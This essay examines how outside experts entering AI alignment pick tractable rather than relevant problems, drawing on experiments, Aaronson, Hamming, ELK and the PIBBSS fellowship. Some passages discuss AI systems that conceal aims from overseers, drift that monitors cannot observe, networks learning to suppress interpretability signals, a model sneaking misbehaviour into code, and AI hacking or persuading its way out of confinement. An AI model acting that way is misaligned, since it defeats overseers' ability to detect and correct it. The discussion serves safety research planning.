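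Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment based on their model, described earlier, of sensible people crowding around a mediocre project. They recruited 180 people, mostly students, through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Diamonds were worth the most, followed by rubies and then topazes. In some rounds, the players knew from the start what one of the mountains contained.

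When the lit mountain held a ruby, the share of hidden mountains that the group explored fell by about 39 percentage points, which is why groups found the diamond so much less often. A topaz there made little difference. Players kept searching if the lit mountain's gem was poor and stopped if it was good enough.

The 5% loss of earnings is tolerable if steady improvement to existing methods is enough to solve alignment. But if safety needs a breakthrough that nobody has made yet, as Wentworth and Yudkowsky believe, the 56% fall in the chance of finding the best gem is the relevant figure.

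The game also suggests who might be most prone to settle. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran versions in which a mountain paid nothing if too many players chose it. With a limit of three, knowing about a ruby no longer reduced earnings, and exploration fell by only about 20 points. With a limit of one, the effect disappeared. So people stopped exploring when following somebody else paid as well as going first. Following is nearly as rewarding in real science, where follow-on projects get about 79% as many citations as the first project, according to an estimate they cite. A newcomer who can get almost full credit for adding a paper to a popular line of alignment research should therefore be more tempted to settle than one whose reputation depends on being first. I found no such comparison in alignment, so this remains a guess.

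One example in their genetic data is Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, which a 1982 study linked to a gene called APOA1. This moderately promising link drew attention away from other candidates, and scientists didn't find the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, found only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and identified the responsible gene in 1991. The two diseases had received similar numbers of publications. Across the whole dataset, an early discovery of middling value delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average.

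Diseases with a promising early gene might differ from the rest in some other way, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for variation that was close to random. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, and scientists tend to examine them first. Whether those genes are promising for a particular disease is close to chance. The results held up when the comparison relied on this variation. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that the ease of studying some things can delay progress on more important ones.

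None of these findings gives a rate for alignment. The players learned what every chosen mountain was worth as soon as the round ended, and the geneticists had a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. A physicist who finishes a paper on phase transitions in neural networks never learns how valuable it was for alignment, and informed people would disagree about it. The players also had no long-held expertise to protect, since they took part for only about an hour and earned roughly 15 euros.

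### How somebody could find the rate

Measuring how common the streetlight effect is would require following newcomers from the day they enter the field. A survey of people already in the field would miss those who tried a hard problem and left, so it would exaggerate the share working on easy ones. Fellowships such as PIBBSS, which bring in people from other disciplines, could supply part of the sample, and funders could add everyone who receives a first alignment grant. The sample should include recent graduates as well as established experts, to test whether experts are more prone to the effect.

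On entering the field, each person would write a dated statement of the risk she wants to reduce, the problem she has chosen, the other problems she considered and why she rejected them. The statement would be dated so that nobody could later change the stated risk to suit the results. Somebody else would then rewrite the problems in plain language and remove names, institutions and disciplines.

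Judges who disagree about how AI is likely to fail would rate each problem by estimating how much completely solving it would reduce the risk the newcomer named. They shouldn't know which problems she chose and which she rejected. Blinding would be imperfect, since any judge who reads about phase transitions will suspect that the newcomer is a physicist, but it would stop judges from rating a famous person's choices more leniently.

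Experts from each newcomer's home field would separately rate how well her existing tools suit each option and how likely she would be to make progress on it. These ratings would help show how often newcomers took the more familiar option when they could have made progress on a more relevant one. The judges would also have to add a few options of their own. The physicist who replaced concealed aims with the timing of abrupt changes never put concealed aims on her list, so comparing her choice only with the options she listed would make it look better than it was.

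Researchers should check whether the judges agree before averaging their ratings. Suppose each of three judges gives 40 of 100 problems a low rating for relevance. If they all pick the same 40, the newcomers who chose those problems chose poorly whichever judge's view of AI is right. But the judges might agree so little that every problem gets a low rating from at least one of them and none gets it from all three. The average is 40% in both cases, but in the second it reflects the judges' disagreement and doesn't show that 40% of newcomers choose irrelevant problems.

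The raters should also score problems chosen by experienced alignment researchers, mixed in with the newcomers' problems. If the experienced researchers' choices score no better, then coming from outside the field has little to do with choosing poorly.

The study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, for example, 40% of physicists and 20% of recent graduates. The whole field has only a few hundred people by some counts, so recruiting 80 physicists could take years, and several programmes would have to pool their entrants. The researchers would then need to wait a few more years and ask everyone what they are working on, because some of those who began with an easy problem will have used it as practice and moved on to the harder one they named at the start. Nobody could have distinguished them at entry from the people who stayed with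 the easy problem.

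## When is it right to start with the problem one can solve?

A newcomer has to choose a problem before anyone can tell whether an easy one will lead to something harder. Many good scientists would tell her to start with a problem she can solve.

### A way to find out you are wrong

Aaronson defends this advice on the grounds that scientists need a way to discover their mistakes. He told Filan that a problem can be the most important in the world and still not be ready for science. Scientists also need data or a clear mathematical theory, because either gives them "something external" they can use to detect errors.

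For a long time, quantum computing theorists had almost no experiments on a scale that interested them, but they could refute false claims on paper because they had an exact definition of a quantum computer. People who build neural networks have little theory of why the networks work, but they can always train another one and see what happens. For decades alignment researchers had neither theory nor data, and Aaronson thought this made scientific progress almost impossible. He changed his mind after language models arrived, because people could now misuse them and researchers could test which safeguards worked.

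In his talk *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) summed up the advice as "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" He thought people might as well do this even if Yudkowsky's pessimism is correct, and asked what agenda would be better.

If a problem has neither data nor theory to work with, Aaronson recommends breaking off a piece that has one or the other. His example is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody knows how far away an answer is, but after writing a 120-page survey of the attempts, he thinks complexity theorists have already solved several problems that anyone would have to solve to get there.

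The history of astronomy offers some support for each side. Johannes Kepler first believed that the five Platonic solids, nested inside one another, explained the sizes of the planets' orbits. Tycho Brahe's observations didn't fit this theory, and working through them eventually led Kepler to elliptical orbits. Without the data, he might have spent his life on the solids. But as Patel points out in his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Copernicus's sun-centred model at first made worse predictions than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. An astronomer who treated the first test as final would have rejected the better theory. Aaronson is right that researchers need an external check, but the checks they can get quickly aren't always reliable.

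### Hamming's reasonable attack

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, thought a problem had to be tractable to be important. In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a March 1986 talk, he observes that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. Success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, but he didn't count them as important problems because nobody had "a reasonable attack" on them.

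Hamming said that a problem is important because one has a reasonable attack on it. Taken alone, that remark could make every solvable problem important. But his three examples would all have enormous consequences if solved, so he was requiring a reasonable attack in addition to large consequences. In the same talk, he recalls asking chemists at lunch why they weren't working on the problems they considered important. He also says that great scientists keep ten or twenty important problems in mind, and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. A researcher who follows his advice may spend this year on something she can solve, but she should be able to name the important problems she hopes to attack later.

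Hamming's criterion is hard to apply to alignment because people disagree about which attacks are reasonable. If neither mathematical theories of agents nor experiments on present systems qualify, then alignment is, like antigravity, not an important problem in Hamming's sense. But physicists can leave antigravity alone for a century without harm, while AI companies will keep building more capable systems whether or not anyone has a reasonable attack on alignment. The criterion can help a researcher choose what to work on, but it isn't a reason to stop worrying about the problems she leaves out.

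Sometimes people have to create the attack. Hamming's example is Claude Shannon, who wanted a code that would carry messages reliably over a noisy line but didn't know how to construct one. Shannon asked instead how well a randomly chosen code would do on average. He proved that the average code does extremely well, and since at least one code must be as good as the average, a good code exists. Everyone knew that his proof left out a serious difficulty, which was how to construct a usable code. Engineers needed more than forty years to find practical codes that came close to his limit.

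### When the simpler version loses the difficulty

One of Aaronson's proposed starting points in *Reform AI Alignment* is a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so a learner can't tell from past observations which colour to expect in 2030. Aaronson offers this as a much simpler analogue of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training and badly later. He suspects the solution is sparsity. A learner that prefers rules with few parts will choose green, because the rule for grue also needs a date.

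A proof that training favours sparse rules would be reassuring about a network that contains a hidden instruction to misbehave after a certain date, since the instruction is an extra part. It would be less reassuring about a capable system that has the wrong aim and can detect that people are testing it. Such a system also uses information about people and tests for other purposes, so it needs no extra part to work out when to behave, and its rule might be as sparse as an honest system's.

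Grue is still a good first problem for someone who intends to add a learner that knows it is being watched. But if her theorem about emeralds turns out well, she may keep proving theorems about emeralds instead of adding that learner.

In an online discussion about simplifying alignment problems for academics, one participant argued that researchers break up complicated problems all the time and often know where to stop. Another thought that anyone who could usefully simplify a problem in a pre-paradigmatic field may already have done the hardest part. The first participant is right about mature fields. A physicist knows from long experience when she can ignore friction, but she has no such experience with deception in AI systems, so she can't rely on the same instinct.

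### The price of demanding relevance first

One response would be to make newcomers prove that a problem is relevant before they start on it, but few could. An academic who has read about alignment for a month can't settle which problems are central when specialists still disagree. If she has to satisfy one school of thought, she may learn only that school's reasons. She might also give up and return to her own field.

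Aaronson told Filan that the alignment movement's emphasis on secrecy and reliance on philosophical argument had helped put him off for years. He joined to work on problems he could make progress on, starting with the watermark, and only later took up ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which is more plausibly relevant to loss of control. If someone had required him to prove his work's relevance in 2022, he would probably have stayed in quantum computing. This is only one case, but it supports the argument for starting with problems one can solve.

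Another argument for starting with the problem one can solve is that useful results sometimes come by luck. In another online discussion, about what universities contribute to AI safety, one participant argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that research with other aims won't help much with some of its core problems. Another replied that progress on the deepest mathematical questions is likely to come from academics who happen to know the right related result, and no committee could identify those academics in advance.

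Both could be true, because somebody still has to notice a lucky connection. An academic who never learns what worries alignment researchers won't recognise that her theorem helps. A funder could therefore let her start with a rough reason for her choice of problem and expect a better one by the time she asks for more money.

### If present systems mislead

Even a well-chosen experiment may not help if future systems fail in ways that present ones don't. Aaronson partly agrees. He told Filan that if AI jumped abruptly from harmless chatbots to systems that secretly plot against people, the problem would sound impossible and he would agree with the pessimists. But he thinks it more likely that the ability to deceive will develop gradually, with clumsy attempts long before any dangerous ones. When someone asked an early GPT model for a sorting program that secretly mistreated the number five,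 the model wrote a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. In early 2023, Aaronson rated this attempt at deception as about the level of a preschooler.

His advice to start with current systems therefore depends on a forecast about how AI will develop. Even if the forecast is correct, gradual improvement gives people a warning only if they can estimate how much bad behavior they are missing. Suppose a system attempts deception 100 times and its overseers catch 90 of the attempts. Its successor also makes 100 attempts but is better at deception, and the overseers catch only 20. They would see deception fall by 78%, even though the number of attempts had not changed.

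Aaronson adds that if no path connects today's dangers to catastrophic ones, there may be less to worry about. That doesn't follow, because the lack of a path could equally mean that the catastrophe will come without any smaller, related failures to learn from first, which is the case he concedes would be hopeless.

But his rule requires either data or a theory, so someone who distrusts experiments on present systems can still follow it by looking for a theory. MIRI and ARC both did this. A theorist avoids misleading data, but she then has to show that her assumptions will hold for systems nobody has built.

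### An example with invented numbers

Small changes in a researcher's estimates can change which problem she should choose. Suppose problem A has a relevance of 1, meaning that solving it would remove all of the risk that worries her, and she has a 1% chance of solving it. Problem B has a relevance of 0.02, and she has a 60% chance of solving it. Multiplying relevance by chance gives an expected value of 0.010 for A and 0.012 for B, so she should choose B because its expected value is slightly higher.

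| Relevance of B | Value of B | Value of A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.010 | B |
| 0.0167 | 0.010 | 0.010 | neither |
| 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.010 | A |

If she has overestimated B's relevance by only a fifth, the two are equal. If B's relevance is really 0.005, she has given up more than two thirds of the value she could have had.

A newcomer can estimate the 60% fairly well because she knows her own methods. She can ask people who have tried A about the 1%, although nobody's estimate will be very good. She knows least about relevance, since it depends on how AI will fail. One participant in the discussion of universities thought research might lose 10% of its usefulness when the researcher doesn't know about the danger from AI, but could also lose 98%. A 10% loss would leave B worth 0.0108, still slightly ahead of A. After a 98% loss, A would be worth about 40 times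 as much as B.

Disagreement about the core problems also lowers the value of A. If there is only an even chance that A matters at all, its value falls to 0.005. B is then worth much more than A if B's relevance is 0.02, but still less than A if B's relevance is 0.005.

The calculation so far leaves out B's value to someone who would use it as preparation for A. Suppose B's relevance is only 0.005, but solving it would raise her chance of solving A from 1% to 3%. If she has time for two attempts, trying A twice is worth about 0.020, while trying B and then A is worth 0.025. But if she follows B with another problem just like it, the total is 0.006. Starting with B is the better plan only if she is at least 73% likely to move on to A.

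An easy problem can also become a poor choice once several other people are working on it. If three others are already working on B, each with an independent 60% chance of solving it, there is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed without her. Even if B's relevance is 0.02, her contribution is worth less than 0.001, while her 1% chance of solving A is worth nearly as much as before.

### When AI systems solve the well-posed problems

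An AI model may be the next to take up problem B. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, including some in theoretical computer science. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

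OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But such a check can't establish whether a result is new or important, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty and considered only seven relevant, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The model also failed on thousands of problems, which OpenAI hasn't published.

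Even with these caveats, the release changes the calculation for a researcher whose strength is solving problems. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of solving problem B anyway. If her own 60% chance is independent of the system's, an assumption that favors her, her expected contribution falls from 0.012 to 0.0012. Problem A keeps its value if nobody can yet state it precisely enough to give to an AI system.

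The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory held in 2026, make a similar argument without the arithmetic. They expect AI systems to keep improving fastest at research with a clear standard of success, because developers can easily reward success there. Alignment lacks such standards, and people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. The organisers conclude that the scarce skill will be finding the right questions and stating them clearly.

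If they are right, a mathematician who enters alignment by asking for a well-posed problem is offering the skill that will soon be easiest to get elsewhere. Aaronson's consulting shop would still be useful, but more for turning a vague worry into a precise question than for answering it. Terence Tao has a similar concern about mathematics itself. In a Caltech lecture described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that further "blind optimization" of it now does harm. Wentworth's ideal physicist may be in a better position than someone who only solves problems, because recognising where a method fits could remain valuable after applying it has become easy.

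But machines may learn to find questions as well. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the manuscripts, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even if they are right, a model extending a mature subject can learn what a good question looks like from thousands of papers, and alignment has no comparable record. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience doubts that current models could have asked the questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. That opinion is informed, but in 2026 such opinions have quickly become outdated.

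Tao has suggested a different bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he thinks ideas now take almost no effort to produce with AI, so the hard part is checking and evaluating them. That bottleneck suits solvers better, because they are good at finding holes in arguments. CNA mentions a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, that runs to roughly 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, one person would need almost 14 years to read it. Lean can do much of that work, but somebody still has to decide whether the definitions capture what people care about. The first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate had a mistake in a definition, and finding it took people who knew the subject.

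Machines that solve problems quickly could also make the streetlight effect less harmful. Until now, a critic judging whether a problem was relevant had to imagine it completely solved. If a machine can solve it in a week, the researcher can look at the answer. The physicist who studies abrupt changes in training could learn exactly when they occur, see that she still knows nothing about concealed aims, and formulate the worry as a different problem, having lost a week instead of five years. But she could also publish the answer and use the machine to get the next one, and at three hours a result she could continue for a very long time.

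## Can reasoning about impact catch the mistake?

Impact reasoning is meant to catch the physicist's mistake before she or a machine starts work on her question. She writes out the steps by which her result would reduce a stated risk, then looks for a step that fails.

People who run social programmes call such a chain of steps a theory of change. *Theories of Change* defines it as a model of how an initiative contributes to its intended result "through a chain of early and intermediate outcomes". Columbia World Projects' *Theory of Change Guidance* (2022) says it should also cover the assumptions, the links to other projects and the possible unintended outcomes. In its example, the "change theory" is that building people's capacity will bring about the desired impact, and the "action theory" explains how particular training courses will build that capacity. Outside experts are usually strong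 on action theory, since they know how their methods will produce a theorem, but much weaker on the change theory of how that theorem would make AI safer.

### A control theorist's first draft

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, close to a desired state by measuring and correcting it. Suppose a control theorist can prove that a system stays stable when she knows its dynamics, meaning the equations for how it changes and responds to corrections. She reads about the danger of losing control of AI and proposes to prove that overseers' corrections will keep an AI's behaviour stable. Her first attempt at reasoning about impact might look like this.

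| Question | Her first answer |
|---|---|
| Which risk should the work reduce? | Loss of control to an AI that conceals aims its developers didn't intend |
| What must be true for the result to reduce it? | Overseers can measure how far the AI has drifted, and somebody has equations for how it responds to correction |
| Who would use the result, and when? | AI developers, eventually |
| Which assumption carries the difficulty? | That somebody has the equations |
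| Would she choose this problem if control theory didn't apply to it? | No |
| It is 2029 and the project has failed. Why? | A good journal published the theorem, but no developer could supply the equations |
| What would make her stop? | Failing to prove the theorem |

The question about 2029 is a pre-mortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. It rests on the idea that people find it easier to explain a failure they imagine has already happened than to admit that their plan might fail. She has to imagine that her work failed to reduce the risk, because imagining a gap in her proof would only give her reasons to check the proof.

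Her last answer is the worst because she is very good at proving such theorems, so she will probably never meet her own condition for stopping. The project could go on for years without making anyone safer.

### Backward from the risk, forward from the tool

The control theorist worked forward from a tool, starting with a kind of theorem and asking where in AI it might apply. Paul Christiano remarks in passing in *My research methodology* that academics typically pick problems by tractability. Working forward from a tool is the natural way to do that.

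To work backward, she would start with the AI that conceals its aims. Somebody has to correct those aims or shut the system down. To do either in time, they have to know something is wrong. They therefore need a measurement that a concealed aim would affect, and in her first draft she assumes they have one.

Working backward can also fail, because the chain may end at something nobody knows how to do. Carol, the newcomer in Wentworth's story, reached that point within seconds. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes research that is too concrete to carry over to AGI and research that is too abstract to connect with practice in time. It notes that people place the same project on opposite sides depending on how they expect AI to go wrong. A researcher can work backward from the goal and forward from what she already knows how to do, but she has to check that the two lines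 of work connect.

People also disagree about how far anyone has got in working backward. *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the problem into four steps and says that solving all four would solve the whole problem. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* is less confident about the field's familiar list of sub-problems, because no specific plan fits them all together. A researcher who picks one can't be very confident that her solution will ever be part of a working whole, so the paper recommends spending at least a little time on the whole problem first.

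### Builders and breakers

One way to test a chain is to have one person defend it and another attack it. Christiano and colleagues presented their research on ELK as a game of this kind. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case in which it might fail. The builder says how the AI should behave in that case, and the breaker describes bad behavior that the training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the case is implausible. If the argument works, the breaker has to find another case, and otherwise the builder has to find another strategy.

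In one builder's proposal for the diamond vault, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching through its cameras, and then supplies the right answers for training. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the watchers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. An AI that answers the way the watchers would gets this case wrong, so training should discourage answering that way.

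The breaker responds with an AI that gives the answers of a watcher thorough enough to check for all hundred. This AI does as well in training as an honest one. But it will stay silent about an attack that relies on physics no human understands, even if it has worked out that the attack is happening.

The breaker claims only that nothing in the strategy rules this AI out, not that training will produce it. Christiano uses this demanding standard because he wants methods that work whatever the facts about neural networks turn out to be. He guessed he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure.

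He also checks the stories of failure. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in atomic detail. He noticed that the AI would have to include its own computer in the simulation, which is impossible, so the story contradicted itself. A less extreme version avoided the contradiction, and he went back to looking for a better method.

In *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025), tsvibt recommends that beginners mostly attack full proposals for safe AI instead of components. Otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", where a component looks sound because the difficulty is hidden in a different component. The control theorist's proof is sound because she has left the hard part to whoever supplies the equations.

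### The control theorist plays three rounds

In the simplest version of her project, a single number represents how far an AI's behaviour has drifted from what its developers want. Without correction, the drift grows by 20% in each round of training. Overseers measure the drift at the start of each round and apply a correction equal to 70% of that measurement. This leaves 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 of the drift, so it halves every round and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds.

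A colleague who studies neural networks plays the breaker and points out that nobody knows whether the 20% figure is right. If the true figure is 80%, each round leaves 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 times the previous drift, so the drift grows by 10% a round despite the correction.

She has a good answer, because the same correction works for any growth rate from zero up to 70%. She can therefore prove stability for that whole range, and overseers will need only a rough estimate of the rate. Control theorists have a large literature on this kind of guarantee. She could easily spend the next five years working on such guarantees, because she has relaxed the assumption of known dynamics in the way her tools handle best.

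In the second round, the breaker supposes that part of the drift, the concealed aim, doesn't affect the overseers' measurements at all. While the visible drift halves every round, the hidden drift grows by 10%. After ten rounds, the visible drift has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size, and the hidden drift has grown to 2.6 times its original size. Control theorists would call the hidden drift unobservable, because an AI with it and an AI without it would produce exactly the same measurements. Neither a better estimate of the growth rate nor a stronger proof about the visible part would help.

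Her chain breaks there, and she can change the project to address it. Suppose interpretability researchers can take a reading of a network's internal activity that shifts slightly when the network has a concealed aim. If the shift is half the reading's standard deviation, overseers need 100 independent readings to see a difference of five standard errors. If it is a tenth, they need 2,500. The hidden drift grows while they collect the readings. She can work out how large the shift must be, and how quickly overseers must act, if they are to catch the drift before it passes a given size. Her collaborators can then measure the shift in networks where someone else has planted a concealed aim.

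In the third round, the breaker supposes that developers retrain the network whenever the reading shifts. Training might then teach the network to keep the aim but suppress the shift. She can reply that developers should use the reading only to decide when to halt training, but this removes most of the repeated corrections her theorems were about. The project is now more relevant but contains less control theory, so she will find out whether she chose it for its relevance or because it used control theory.

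If she carries on, she can give better answers to the questions in the table. The team that decides whether a training run should continue would use the result, and would need it before the run begins. She will stop if, by the end of 2027, none of the readings her collaborators have tried shifts by at least a tenth of a standard deviation in the planted networks.

The game can also mislead people. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained that it encourages them to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. His example was a network that developers reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker can object that the network might learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamond. Rather than abandon the method, he would run experiments to find out under what conditions this happens. The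 control theorist could likewise train a small network against the reading and see whether it learns to suppress the shift. She would learn whether the problem is already urgent, though a negative result wouldn't establish that a more capable network would also fail to learn it.

### Will she just find another reason?

The main objection is that a person who wants to keep her project can write whatever steps she needs to justify it, as Wentworth's flinching model in *The Field of AI Alignment* would predict.

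A commenter on the post had discussed research directions with many people, and in his experience they rarely insist that their work will solve alignment. They concede the criticism but keep believing that their research is valuable, perhaps as one part of a bigger solution or a step toward something better. The control theorist could do the same after losing the second round, by saying that her theorem covers the visible drift and that somebody else will deal with the hidden part.

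The same commenter gave the best response, which is that being a useful part of a bigger solution is itself a difficult design constraint. The expert would have to name the other parts, say who is working on them, and check that her theorem could use what they produce. If nobody is working on the hidden drift, or if solving it would make her theorem unnecessary, then she is only hoping that the theorem is part of a bigger solution.

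Another commenter thought that a rejected assumption tends to come back in a different plan. He imagined someone who believes that developers can keep an AI safely confined, until critics convince him that a very capable AI could hack or persuade its way out. This person then proposes to release AI systems in stages and recall any that behave badly, which again assumes that the systems won't be capable enough to prevent the recall.

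Writing the steps down helps because a reader can cross out an assumption in one version and look for it in the next. It also lets critics discuss a choice without guessing at motives. In August 2026, for example, researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog explained why they had tested AI agents on reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy. One reason was that many of these failures have public benchmarks, whereas success at ELK is hard to judge. Because the researchers acknowledged choosing the task partly for its tractability, a critic can go straight to asking whether agents that do well on this measurable task would also do well on ELK.

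A stopping condition is harder to explain away than an argument, as long as researchers set it before they have results to defend. ARC came close to setting one when it wrote that it might look for a new direction if its no-coincidence conjecture turned out to be false. But a condition can also be a rationalisation, as the control theorist's first one was. A condition that depends on output will also drive people off hard problems, just as short grants do. The control theorist's revised condition depends on whether a concealed aim leaves a detectable trace, which is the assumption that makes her work relevant.

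She will also have good reasons to revise the chain as AI changes. BetterEvaluation, a site about evaluating programmes, recommends reviewing a theory of change when people dispute it, when little evidence supports it, or when the context has changed significantly. If she keeps dated copies of earlier versions, others can check whether she changed the steps because she learned something or because the stopping date was getting close.

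tsvibt suggests making it less painful to give up. The advice warns people to notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it would bring them recognition or funding. It also tells them that they may decide the hard problems cost too much, and that admitting this is healthier than taking a loosely related job and pretending it addresses them. A control theorist who can say "I would rather work on power grids" has less need to believe that power grids will save us from a deceptive AI.

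### Numbers and missing knowledge

People may also be tempted to calculate the odds that a long chain holds. Suppose the control theorist's chain has six steps, and she gives each an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has a 26% chance of holding. At 90% per step it would have a 53% chance, and at 70% a 12% chance. She can't tell 70% from 90% for a step such as "developers will halt an expensive training run because of this reading", so her total could be off by a large factor even if each estimate looks reasonable.

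*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives a similar warning about counting how many assumptions in a safety argument could fail without the whole argument failing. A paper might claim an impressive margin of six even though a careful reader would find none of its arguments conclusive. Rough numbers are still useful for finding the weakest step, since a reader may be sure that one step is much weaker than the others without knowing how weak it is.

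A newcomer may not even know which steps are missing. Kezar, Gehrke and Elrod (2015), in *Implicit theories of change*, studied people trying to reform science teaching on 11 campuses. They point out that novices have less experience to help them correct their unstated theories of how change happens, so those theories may affect their success even more. The control theorist could have studied her table for a month without thinking of hidden drift. But once she had written that overseers "can measure how far the AI has drifted", someone who knew about ELK could quickly see the mistake.

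That person also has to be willing to point it out. *What just happened?* accuses a large part of the alignment community of accepting arguments about how to make AGI go well while almost never calling out people who misused them. The essay is mainly about the leaders of AI companies, but a newcomer's written chain will do little good if its readers are too polite to criticize it.

### Do such exercises change what people work on?

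Christiano's career offers some evidence that reasoning about impact can catch the mistake. One of his earlier projects was iterated amplification, in which people and AI assistants break hard tasks into parts that a person can judge. According to Christiano and colleagues, ARC turned to ELK because he had concluded that the most severe obstacles to amplification and debate would remain even if those methods otherwise worked.

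The change wasn't quick, however. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked why the problem with amplification had persuaded Christiano to look for a different algorithm, when people had raised what seemed to be the same kind of objection years earlier. Christiano recalled discussing an example of the problem at a workshop in about 2016, but in mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. He added that he had always been able to tell a story of how amplification might fail, and that he had left theory for a while to help get applied work going. So he knew of a possible failure for years, and other considerations also helped determine what he worked on.

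Wentworth expects less from argument. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he says the most important advice for new researchers is probably to tackle the most important problems, but he mostly expects those who aren't already convinced to learn this "the hard way", as he did before he came to alignment. One of his critics had a higher opinion of the researchers he knew at ARC and two other safety organisations. He thought they cared about the big problem, and that they would want to know, and would work out, if their work obviously wouldn't help even if it succeeded.

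These are individual impressions, and neither man compared people who had done such an exercise with people who hadn't. They may also have different people in mind. Impact reasoning could work well for a control theorist who has overlooked the hidden drift and wants to know whether her theorem matters, but fail for one who has noticed the drift and would rather not think about it.

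## Do mentors and training programmes keep outside experts on relevant problems?

The control theorist found the gap in her project because a colleague pointed it out. Several training programmes try to give newcomers such a colleague. A critical mentor knows the alignment problem and challenges the expert's choice of problem as well as the quality of her work, though mentors can easily address only the quality. None of the main programmes seems to have compared the problems its participants worked on with the ones they would have chosen without the programme, so most of the evidence consists of organisers', mentors' and participants' opinions afterwards.

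### Philosophers, physicists and neuroscientists at PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) aims more directly at outside experts than the other programmes. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines with alignment researchers. In 2022, its first year, the fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, and four from neuroscience or cognitive science. The rest came from fields such as biology and economics. The fellows read about AI risk for six weeks and then did research for twelve.

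The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought that academic and professional incentives could influence which topics fellows chose, how they framed them and what they tried to produce. For example, they suspected that fellows aimed for papers when a forum post would have let other researchers criticise the idea sooner. This is only the organisers' impression, but it comes from watching outside experts at work. They planned to be more careful about accepting people with such competing incentives. If they took that policy very far, they would turn away most of the established academics the fellowship is meant to attract.

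Slightly more than half of the projects dealt with conceptual foundations, such as what makes something an agent or how complex systems adapt. Roughly half of these gained momentum. The questions resembled ones already studied in the fellows' own disciplines, and the organisers say they gently pushed fellows towards the versions that matter for alignment. They also say such work would mostly make AI safer indirectly, by helping people foresee how AI systems will behave or specify how they should.

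About five other fellows tried to apply ideas from their fields to the machine-learning systems that companies build. The organisers thought this area was very likely to be critically important, but progress was less reliable and mentors were less excited by the results. A biologist who wants to apply evolutionary theory to deep learning first needs a detailed account of how the two correspond, and nobody had one. Most of the successful projects came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

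So even with mentors, fellows made progress most consistently on problems that resembled those of their home fields and would contribute least directly to making AI safer. The streetlight effect would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible division of labour, if the conceptual questions are important and philosophers are the right people to answer them. The organisers hold roughly that view. Clem_acs, who had led one of the later fellowships, argued in a discussion with a critic that breakthroughs in understanding agency and minds would be valuable in many possible futures and would probably inform practical work soon.

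### Reports, and mentors who encourage

In 2023, Nora and Dusan accepted 18 fellows, found 11 mentors and asked every fellow for a project report at the start, middle and end. Each report set out the research goal, the plan, a theory of change, a pre-mortem and any progress. The organisers believe the reports helped fellows produce more and better research. But that year they also brought everyone together in Prague for six weeks, added a closing symposium, and admitted fellows with about three more years of research experience on average. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

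Research may also increase and improve without becoming more relevant. Nora and Dusan don't say how many fellows changed or dropped a project because a report exposed a weak step, which would be the most useful figure.

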